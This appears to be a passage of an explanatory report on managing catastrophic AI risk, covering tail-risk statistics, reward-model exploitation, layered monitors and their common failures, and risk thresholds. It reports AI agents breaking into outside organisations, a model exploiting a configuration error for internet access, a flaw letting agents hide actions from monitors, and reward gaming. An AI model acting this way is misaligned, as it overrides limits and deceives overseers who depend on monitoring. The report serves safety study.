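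The paper's introduction describes a guarantee for samples of limited size, but the theorem behind the main method holds only as the number of rated prompts grows without limit. This matters most for extreme tails, because the team set its cutoffs on 6,000 prompts. The worst 10% contained 600 prompts, while the worst 1 in 10,000 would contain less than one.

Both guarantees need a maximum possible loss, which is easy to set for a toxicity score but hard to set for a disaster. Suppose the maximum is $100 billion and a developer sees no losses in 3,500 tests. By the rule of three, the chance of the maximum loss could still be as high as about 1 in 1,170 per use. A 95% guarantee that holds for every possible distribution therefore cannot limit the average loss in the worst 1% of uses to less than about $8.6 billion.

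The guarantees also depend on future queries resembling the sample. Zollo and colleagues calculated a bound on median toxicity from ordinary queries, then checked it on queries written to provoke harmful answers. The true figure, 0.00083, exceeded the bound of 0.00078. A corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the true figure. Calculating it required nearly 39,000 of the hostile queries, which a developer would not have for an attack nobody had thought of.

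### Catastrophic Goodhart

All of these methods depend on a score, and the score can be wrong. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when the penalty in RLHF protects against this. They write the measured reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of a reply and X is the reward model's error. RLHF looks for the model that maximises the average of U minus β times a penalty, where β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model P and the original model Q:

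KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is small when the new model gives almost every reply about the same probability as before. The hope is that a model close to the original cannot exploit the errors much.

That hope fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a reply from the original model has a 1/t² chance of earning a reward above t, which is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2. Suppose also that tuning raises the probability of those replies to 10/t and reduces the probabilities of all other replies proportionally. The table compares this case with a light-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

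| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Heavy tail: gain in average reward | Heavy tail: KL penalty | Light tail: gain in average reward | Light tail: KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 10 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same gain at a penalty arbitrarily close to zero by giving rarer and more extreme replies, while with the light tail the penalty stays at about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some model earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily low penalty. If the extreme rewards come from errors and true value has a light tail, that model is no more useful than the original.

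In the last row of the table, the new model differs from the original in only 1 reply in 100,000, so ordinary tests would barely detect the difference. CVaR training would not catch it either, because it uses the replies with the lowest scores, and the replies that differ have the highest.

The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the penalty and the true value could well both grow during training instead. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the penalty at a fixed level, which is common practice. They also show that the penalty can work. If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit.

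The team tested whether rewards are light-tailed in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A program that searched for high-scoring strings found nothing alarming. A model that used the best of them 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, while incurring a KL penalty of more than 13.

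This is reassuring about those two models, but samples of that size reveal little about rarer rewards, and no program can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light tails are also not enough by themselves to protect true quality. In earlier experiments by other researchers, it fell as training raised measured reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality were not independent in those experiments, because replies with large errors may also be low in quality.

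Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can create a new problem. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the reward cannot fall below −1, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Adversarial training

Developers can pay people to look for severe failures instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), using a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character got hurt. They defined a "catastrophe" as an injury that the classifier let through.

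Contractors wrote passages that fooled the classifier, and the team retrained it on them. Another language model paraphrased these passages to provide more examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

After this training, contractors with the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. Contractors without the tool took 44 minutes, up from 20. Some failures remained, but they tended to be milder.

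On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. That result is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the rate could easily have improved or worsened without the test detecting it. The team had set the classifier to be very strict, and it blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. Readers still rated the stories that got through about as highly as unfiltered ones. A story generator can try again when a continuation is blocked, but a payment system that blocked a quarter of legitimate transfers would be useless.

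Researchers have since automated much of the search for failures. As Eshra and colleagues point out, automated red teaming finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that cause them, so the number it finds does not show how probable they are. Those failures can still be useful training examples. Ziegler and colleagues say that for this training to succeed, the attacks have to cover the space of catastrophic inputs well enough. They also assume that someone can recognise a catastrophe in training, which is easier for a broken arm in a story than for an outage that builds up over many steps.

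### Disasters missing from the data

In practice, developers using these methods calculate every average from a sample. If System B's developer trained it on 10 million replies, the chance that any of them would trigger the $100 billion disaster is 1 in 100,000. If none did, the disaster would add nothing to the sample average of (L − t)₊ at any threshold t. Training on the worst 1% of replies, or even the worst 0.001%, would then only make System B better at avoiding $1 mistakes.

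A developer can add simulated disasters to the training data, which helps with disasters that somebody has imagined and can simulate convincingly. The developer decides how much weight to give each one by judging its probability and severity, much as experts chose ε for the warehouse robot.

Training may also prevent a disaster missing from the data if it removes a cause that the disaster shares with the sampled failures. A better score on those failures does not show that it has. Ziegler and colleagues found greater robustness to attacks similar to those they had trained on, which is a weaker result than preventing a new kind of failure. A more demanding test would exclude a whole kind of failure from training. The data for the harmful-answers task cover 19 categories of harm, so a team could train on the worst replies in 18 and measure the tail in the last.

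## Limiting how much damage one failure can do

A spending limit of $10,000 a day caps what an AI agent can lose through bad payments, even if the fault behind them never appeared in its training data. Engineers of older machines also use limits when they cannot estimate how often something will fail. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives the example of a federal rule that a single brake failure may at most double an airliner's stopping distance. According to the guidance, the circumstances of these failures vary too much for anyone to determine their frequency, but the rule provides enough safety without that figure.

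### Limits and what they cost

Expected annual loss is the number of uses per year multiplied by the probability of failure, the probability that a failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. The limits below reduce the terms other than the model's probability of failure.

| Limit | What it reduces | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Chance that a failure causes harm, and severity | Unusual tasks need a person to grant access |
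| Caps on spending and transaction size | Severity | Large legitimate payments need approval |
| Delays before irreversible actions | Chance that a failure causes harm | Urgent actions wait too |
| Staged release | Number of uses before someone finds a fault | Most users wait for the product |
| Separation between systems | Severity | Duplicate equipment, less shared data |
| Shutdown and recovery plans | Severity | Drills, backups and needless stoppages |
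| More than one model provider | Severity of a fault in one model | Two sets of contracts and tests |

Caps matter most when losses are heavy-tailed. In the earlier Pareto example with a tail index of 1.1 and a mean loss of $11 million, capping losses at $100 million would affect only about 1 loss in 160 but cut the mean to $4.7 million.

A cap on each transaction is not enough, because a million wrong refunds of $100 still cost $100 million. The owner also needs a cap on the daily total. Both caps limit only the money moved. An agent could still stop a factory by canceling a $50 software subscription, so its permissions have to rule that out.

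A delay helps only if someone is checking. Suppose staff take 12 hours on average to notice a bad payment and are equally likely to notice it in any hour. A 24-hour hold would let about 14% of bad payments through, and a 48-hour hold about 2%.

Separating systems stops a disaster in one from spreading to the others. System B had a 0.1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. If its owner divided the work among ten separate systems, and a disaster could damage only one of them, disasters would be as frequent as before but would cost $10 billion each. If all ten shared a password or update server, a single disaster could again cost $100 billion.

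With a staged release, fewer people use a new version before the developer finds its faults. Suppose the new version causes harm in 1 use in 100,000, and the developer needs three days to notice and withdraw it. At 100 million uses a day, a full release would cause about 3,000 harms, while a release to 1% of users would cause about 30. But the smaller release would have only 1 million uses a day, so a fault that occurs once in a billion uses would take nearly three years on average to appear.

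### Stopping a failure and recovering from it

Some losses grow until somebody stops them. An agent that loses $10,000 a minute costs $600,000 in an hour and about $100 million in a week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for pausing the company's internal training and tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.

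A response can begin only after the monitoring system detects a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face a week after it happened. Victims may not notice either. Models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

A shutdown system can be broken without anyone knowing. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares such hidden failures to a flat spare tyre. If a shutdown switch breaks once every ten years on average and staff test it once a year, it will be out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4%.

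Recovery requires a copy saved before the fault. In February 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to game its rewards. It went back to an earlier saved version, changed the training tasks and continued from there. Anthropic lost three days of training, but the model had not yet done anything outside the company that restoring a saved copy could not undo.

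### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Developers often combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous case in 100, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same case once in a million. But some causes defeat every safeguard at once. If each of n safeguards misses a share q of cases, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, then

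P(all n miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and β = 5%, the first term is 5 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The safeguards fail together about 500 times as often as independent safeguards would.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Cases per million that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 5% | 501 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

If 5% of misses have a common cause (β = 5%), adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change the result, but halving β would cut the result in half.

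Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. They look for features that could make several components fail together, such as a shared design, installation method or maintenance schedule. The formula extends their beta-factor model. *Beta Factor Model*, a PTC software manual, describes this model as the most basic one. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, although a real one might disable only two out of three.

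When a fault at a nuclear plant could have affected several redundant components, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts its estimate of the chance that they fail together. In its experience, this shared risk often accounts for a substantial part of the fault's importance. An AI developer could do the same after a monitor misses an attack, by assuming that similar monitors might miss it too.

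Aviation guidance treats having a backup and keeping it separate as different protections. The FAA's 1988 guidance, replaced in 2024, lists redundancy and isolation among its fail-safe principles and warns that using only one principle is seldom enough. A second engine provides redundancy, and isolation keeps a fire in one engine from disabling the other.

As with flight software, testing for independence still requires a very large number of cases. For a common cause to add no more joint misses than chance does, it must account for at most about 1 in 10,000 of a safeguard's misses. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 30,000 misses by one safeguard, none of them shared by both of the others. At a miss rate of 1%, collecting that many misses would take about 3 million dangerous test cases.

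### Independence between AI models

Safeguards can miss the same cases even if none of them affects the others. Suppose 1% of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and each of three safeguards misses 90% of the hard requests and 0.1% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses about 1 dangerous request in 100 overall. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, about 7 dangerous requests in 1,000 get past all three, because 73% of the hard ones do.

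Copies of one model are likely to find the same cases hard. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, or about 1.5.

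Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure of similarity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggested overlapping training data as one possible cause.

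*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that results like these depend on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how they expect independent models to behave. Models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is hard, not because they share a flaw. This is a good reason not to blame training data too quickly, but a case that gets past every safeguard is dangerous whatever the cause. The choice of questions is a bigger problem for safety, because results on exam and forecasting questions are weak evidence of how often two monitors would miss the same attack.

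A second provider is most useful during an outage, when a firm can see that one model has stopped working and switch to the other. If a model gives a plausible wrong answer, the firm has no sign that it should switch. Comparing the two models' answers would catch some of these errors, but not those that both models make.

Training methods can share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed which of seven conditions, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, could defeat each of seven methods for making AI safe. Three relatively cheap methods shared almost all their weaknesses: RLHF, a version of RLHF that uses feedback from an AI model, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Methods with fewer of these weaknesses tended to cost more or produce less capable systems. Dung and Mai based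 these ratings on argument rather than experiment, and call their analysis exploratory.

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That could help its defences keep up with more capable systems, but the defences could also share more weaknesses. A spending limit in a bank's own software, or a computer with no internet connection, fails for different reasons from an AI monitor. Adding one of these to an AI monitor will usually protect more than adding a second AI monitor with the same miss rate.

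### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a staged release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company says can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly with restrictions on cyber work. Only a small group of testers would have access for advanced cyber work at first, and more defenders would get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

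This limits how many people can direct the model's strongest abilities, but not how much damage an approved tester could do, so OpenAI also relies on other safeguards. In tests that tried to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later investigation are meant to catch the remaining 8.5%.

Restricting users also doesn't prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself, which could happen inside OpenAI before release. For these, the company uses monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its internal training and tests takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

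False alarms are another drawback, especially in long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops 1 legitimate action in 1,000, a task of 500 actions has a 39% chance of at least one interruption. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Defenders without access to Astra must also wait to use it to find flaws in their own systems.

### The training pauses of 2026

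After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. During the pause, it strengthened the isolation of its training systems and reduced their standing permissions. It designed the new controls so that breaking into one part of the system would not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says the work was very costly and caused long delays.

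The pause limited how many risky training runs could take place before these changes. It did not stop smaller training runs, withdraw models already in public use, or apply to other companies. It also did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and OpenAI paused training again. OpenAI resumed on October 1 after barring internet access for its most advanced training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

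The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A weakness like this could defeat several monitors at once if they all relied on the same record of actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

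Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. The company said it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that can block a suspicious action before it runs. It also asked outside testers to state clear limits in their instructions and check that the environment is sealed. By August 31, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks remained paused until staff could review them.

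Anthropic later said that its pre-release audits had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe. Both companies' pauses lowered the risk for a few weeks, but any lasting benefit depends on the changes they made before restarting.

### Harms that limits cannot contain

A spending cap does not limit the harm from dangerous information. If a model reveals how to make a weapon, one answer may be enough to cause that harm, and the developer cannot retract the answer once people have copied it. Delays and permissions therefore have to take effect before the answer leaves the system.

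Copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, removes most of the other limits, because whoever has the copy can run it without the developer's monitors, caps or shutdown switch. A limit on outgoing data could slow a theft. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 200 days. The same limit would not stop the theft of a secret that fits on one page. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights.

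Limits may also fail against a system that is much better than people at finding ways around them. The MIRI essay supports sharply restricting what a new AI system can reach while researchers study it, but its author doubts that this would make a catastrophe from a hostile superintelligence many times less likely. A safeguard's miss rate on ordinary errors is a poor guide to how often it would fail against such a system, because the system could look for the cases the safeguard misses.

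Many small actions can add up to a large loss even when every agent stays within its limits. If 100,000 agents may each sell $10,000 of shares a day, together they can sell $1 billion. Agents that run the same model and read the same news might all sell at once. A firm can cap the total for its own agents, but only someone who sees the whole market can limit the combined effect. Stock exchanges can halt trading after a steep fall in prices. When agents at thousands of firms send messages or change software, it is much less clear who could track their combined effect or stop them.

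## Deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept

Safeguards and limits always leave some risk, which engineers call residual risk. Somebody has to decide whether it is small enough to accept. Many older industries compare it with a number fixed in advance, while AI developers mostly rely on judgement.

### Numerical limits in other fields

To compare a plant with a numerical limit, engineers first have to estimate the plant's risk. Probabilistic risk assessment does this by splitting an accident into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a refinery has a gas leak once in ten years, the shut-off valve fails in 1 leak in 100, and the escaping gas then meets a spark 1 time in 10. The chance of an explosion is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the explosion would kill one worker, that is very roughly the highest risk from a single source that a well-run US oil company routinely accepts,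 according to the MIRI essay, which draws on its author's experience as a refinery engineer. It is also close to the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

A limit for one death does not settle the limit for a thousand. For this, regulators use frequency-consequence curves, which plot how often accidents kill N or more people. A typical limit has the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths, C is the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and a sets how much stricter the limit becomes as accidents get larger. With C at 1 in 1,000 a year:

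| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency if a = 1 | Highest yearly frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

If a = 1, a plant at the limit has the same expected number of deaths from accidents that kill 1 million to 10 million people as from accidents that kill 10 to 100. If a = 2, nearly all the expected deaths come from small accidents.

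Regulators disagree widely about how much risk of a large accident to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Regulators agree more about the acceptable risk to any one person, for which many use 1 in a million a year.

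Some regulators set two limits on risk. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this rule vague and say it can stifle innovation.

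People sometimes accept much higher risks for themselves. According to the MIRI essay, NASA limits the chance of killing the crew to 1 in 270 per mission, while the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. At NASA's limit, a programme of 100 missions would have a 31% chance of losing at least one crew. Astronauts know the danger and choose to fly, but people harmed by an AI system may never have agreed to its use.

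The European Union's Solvency II rules limit a different risk, the failure of an insurance company. An insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 year in 200, a standard known as 99.5% value at risk (VaR). A disaster rarer than that, such as System B's, would hardly change the capital requirement.

A limit also has to specify which risks count towards it. The US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, according to Koessler and colleagues. Risks add up across AI models in the same way. If each of 20 models meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined risk could still be about 1 in 5,000 a year.

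### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Leading AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

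OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI sets no maximum probability for severe harm, so two reviewers could both call a risk sufficiently low when one had 1 in 1,000 in mind and the other 1 in a million.

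OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also organises the company's approach around safeguards, from isolated test environments during research to protections against misuse after release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 took a similar approach, and both companies have since revised them. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to do so, though Anthropic planned to consider likelihood later. The MIRI essay, written in December 2025, says its author knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

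GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of cyber capability. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The 2025 framework said that OpenAI would halt development at this point until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, and that OpenAI expected to update the framework before reaching that level. In mid-August the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much Astra-related research was on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard. The threshold led to action, including the pauses and restricted access described earlier, but outsiders could not tell from it how much risk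 OpenAI was accepting when it went ahead.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against what their competitors do, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

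### The case for and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues argue that a numerical limit on risk would address what society cares about, the likelihood and size of harm, while a model's capabilities are only a rough guide to both. Setting limits in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. Fixing the number in advance would also make it harder for a company to convince itself that a model's risk is acceptable once the model is ready to sell.

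The main objection to setting a limit on these risks is that nobody can yet estimate them reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and the necessary knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence on likely attackers. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could make manipulation harder by having separate assessors estimate each step towards a disaster, so that no one person controls the total.

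Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which developers use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance a year that an AI model helps someone carry out an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that 50 people a year would try, and that a model with a certain capability would give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is about 5%. If safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, the risk is still about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the limit. The developer would need safeguards that miss at most 1 attempt in 5,000, or would have to keep the capability out of the model.

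If the true number of attackers were 500 instead of 50, the safeguards could be allowed to miss only 1 attempt in 50,000. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates, for now, to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a limit could, for example, require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. A weak estimate can justify those steps more easily than an automatic ban or approval.

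### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A very small calculated probability can be less reassuring than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the calculation might contain a mistake, and that this possibility belongs in the estimate. If X is the disaster and A is the event that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

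Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The overall risk is about 11 in a million, of which about 10 in a million comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 10 in a million. Cutting the chance of a mistake to a tenth would help much more, reducing the overall risk to about 2 in a million.

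Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to the MIRI essay, Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the project if the chance of this was higher than 3 in a million, and the scientists were reassured by their calculations. But nuclear physicists could make large mistakes. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

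Even if a calculation puts the risk at exactly zero, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong would bring the total risk to Compton's limit if the risk in that case were 0.3%. A second analysis can lower the chance of error, but two analyses that share a wrong assumption will fail together, as similar safeguards do. The probability of disaster if the analysis is wrong is also hard to estimate, because analysts have to base it on what they would have believed without their main argument.

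### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists usually weigh the cost of a precaution against the losses they expect it to prevent. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that uncertainty about the worst outcomes can dominate this comparison.

He asked how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption (goods and services) in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little, so the answer depends on how poor a catastrophe might leave them. Leaving aside the usual discount for time, its average value relative to a unit today is

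E[c^(−η)]

where c is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

Weitzman assumed that log c follows a normal distribution whose spread nobody knows exactly. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with a heavier tail, so the chance that log c falls by more than z shrinks roughly as 1/z^ν. The exponent ν grows with the amount of data.

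When ν = 3, a fall to a hundredth is about 8 times less likely than a fall to a tenth, because it is twice as large on a log scale, but it makes an extra unit 100 times more valuable. A fall to a ten-thousandth is twice as large again, so it is about another 8 times less likely, but it makes the extra unit another 10,000 times more valuable. Probability multiplied by value keeps growing as the falls get larger, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More data raises ν, but no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

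Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" means that people should give up almost everything they have to make the worst future slightly less poor. Weitzman did not recommend that, and he accepted that consumption could have a floor. A floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the floor is. With η = 2, a one-in-a-million chance of falling to a hundredth of today's consumption adds 0.01 to the average value, while the same chance of falling to a ten-thousandth adds 100.

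In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these special conditions imply that society should pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, but no society does this for asteroids. He also stressed that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

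That last reply is stronger for climate change, which develops over decades, than for an AI disaster that could unfold in hours. The theorem has another limitation when the feared outcome is extinction, because it values providing more consumption to people after a catastrophe, and that is useless if nobody survives. A society worried about extinction has to compare ways of making it less likely, which requires at least a rough estimate of its probability.

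### The ruin argument and the cost of waiting

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool when a loss would end everything, because a society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles their money 99% of the time and takes all of it 1% of the time. Each round nearly doubles the gambler's expected wealth, but the gambler has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

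Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone. They leave nuclear accidents to ordinary risk management because the damage is more local. They want anyone who introduces a technology that could cause global ruin to prove that it is safe. The principle would not cover an AI failure confined to one firm, but a system that could copy itself widely and resist shutdown would be a strong candidate for it.

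Eventual ruin is not certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance over all time is less than 2%. A short period of high risk may be tolerable if it leads to lasting safety, but lasting safety is hard to guarantee in advance.

Sunstein (2005) argues in *Laws of Fear* that a strict precautionary principle can forbid every option, because doing nothing has risks too. Halting AI research might avert an AI disaster but leave the world without a tool that could have stopped a pandemic. The narrower rule of Taleb and colleagues avoids this problem when only one option threatens ruin. If acting and not acting both threaten ruin, people still have to compare probabilities.

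Delay also does ordinary harm. Suppose a new AI system would lead to medicines that save 100,000 lives a year. A five-year delay would lead to 500,000 deaths that the medicines would have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay. But the delay might not lower the risk at all if nobody used the time for safety work or if another developer released a similar system anyway.

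### Scenarios and stress tests

Some methods, such as stress tests, can help even when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. A bank regulator describes a severe recession, and each bank calculates how much it would lose and whether it would have enough capital left. A regulator could do the same for AI by asking each bank what would happen, and whether it would fail, if a widely used model gave faulty answers for three days.

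*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) builds on a similar exercise for terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers know which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

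Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to do this regularly for AI, and to add probabilities. One group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its yearly probability and the loss it would cause. The organisers would publish the results, add them to the estimates from real disasters, and commission another story. The expected annual loss from the imagined disasters is again the frequency of each kind times its severity, added up over every kind.

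The figures below are invented to show what such an exercise could produce.

| Imagined disaster | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network fails for a week | 1 in 500 | $20 billion | $40 million |
| AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid | 1 in 2,000 | $100 billion | $50 million |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $100 million |
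| All three | about 1 in 400 | | $190 million |

The least likely disaster contributes more than half of the expected loss. The chance of any disaster in a given year is below 1 in 200, so the 99.5% VaR is zero. All the losses fall within the worst 0.5% of years, which gives an expected shortfall of about $38 billion. An analyst who used only past losses would put all these figures at zero.

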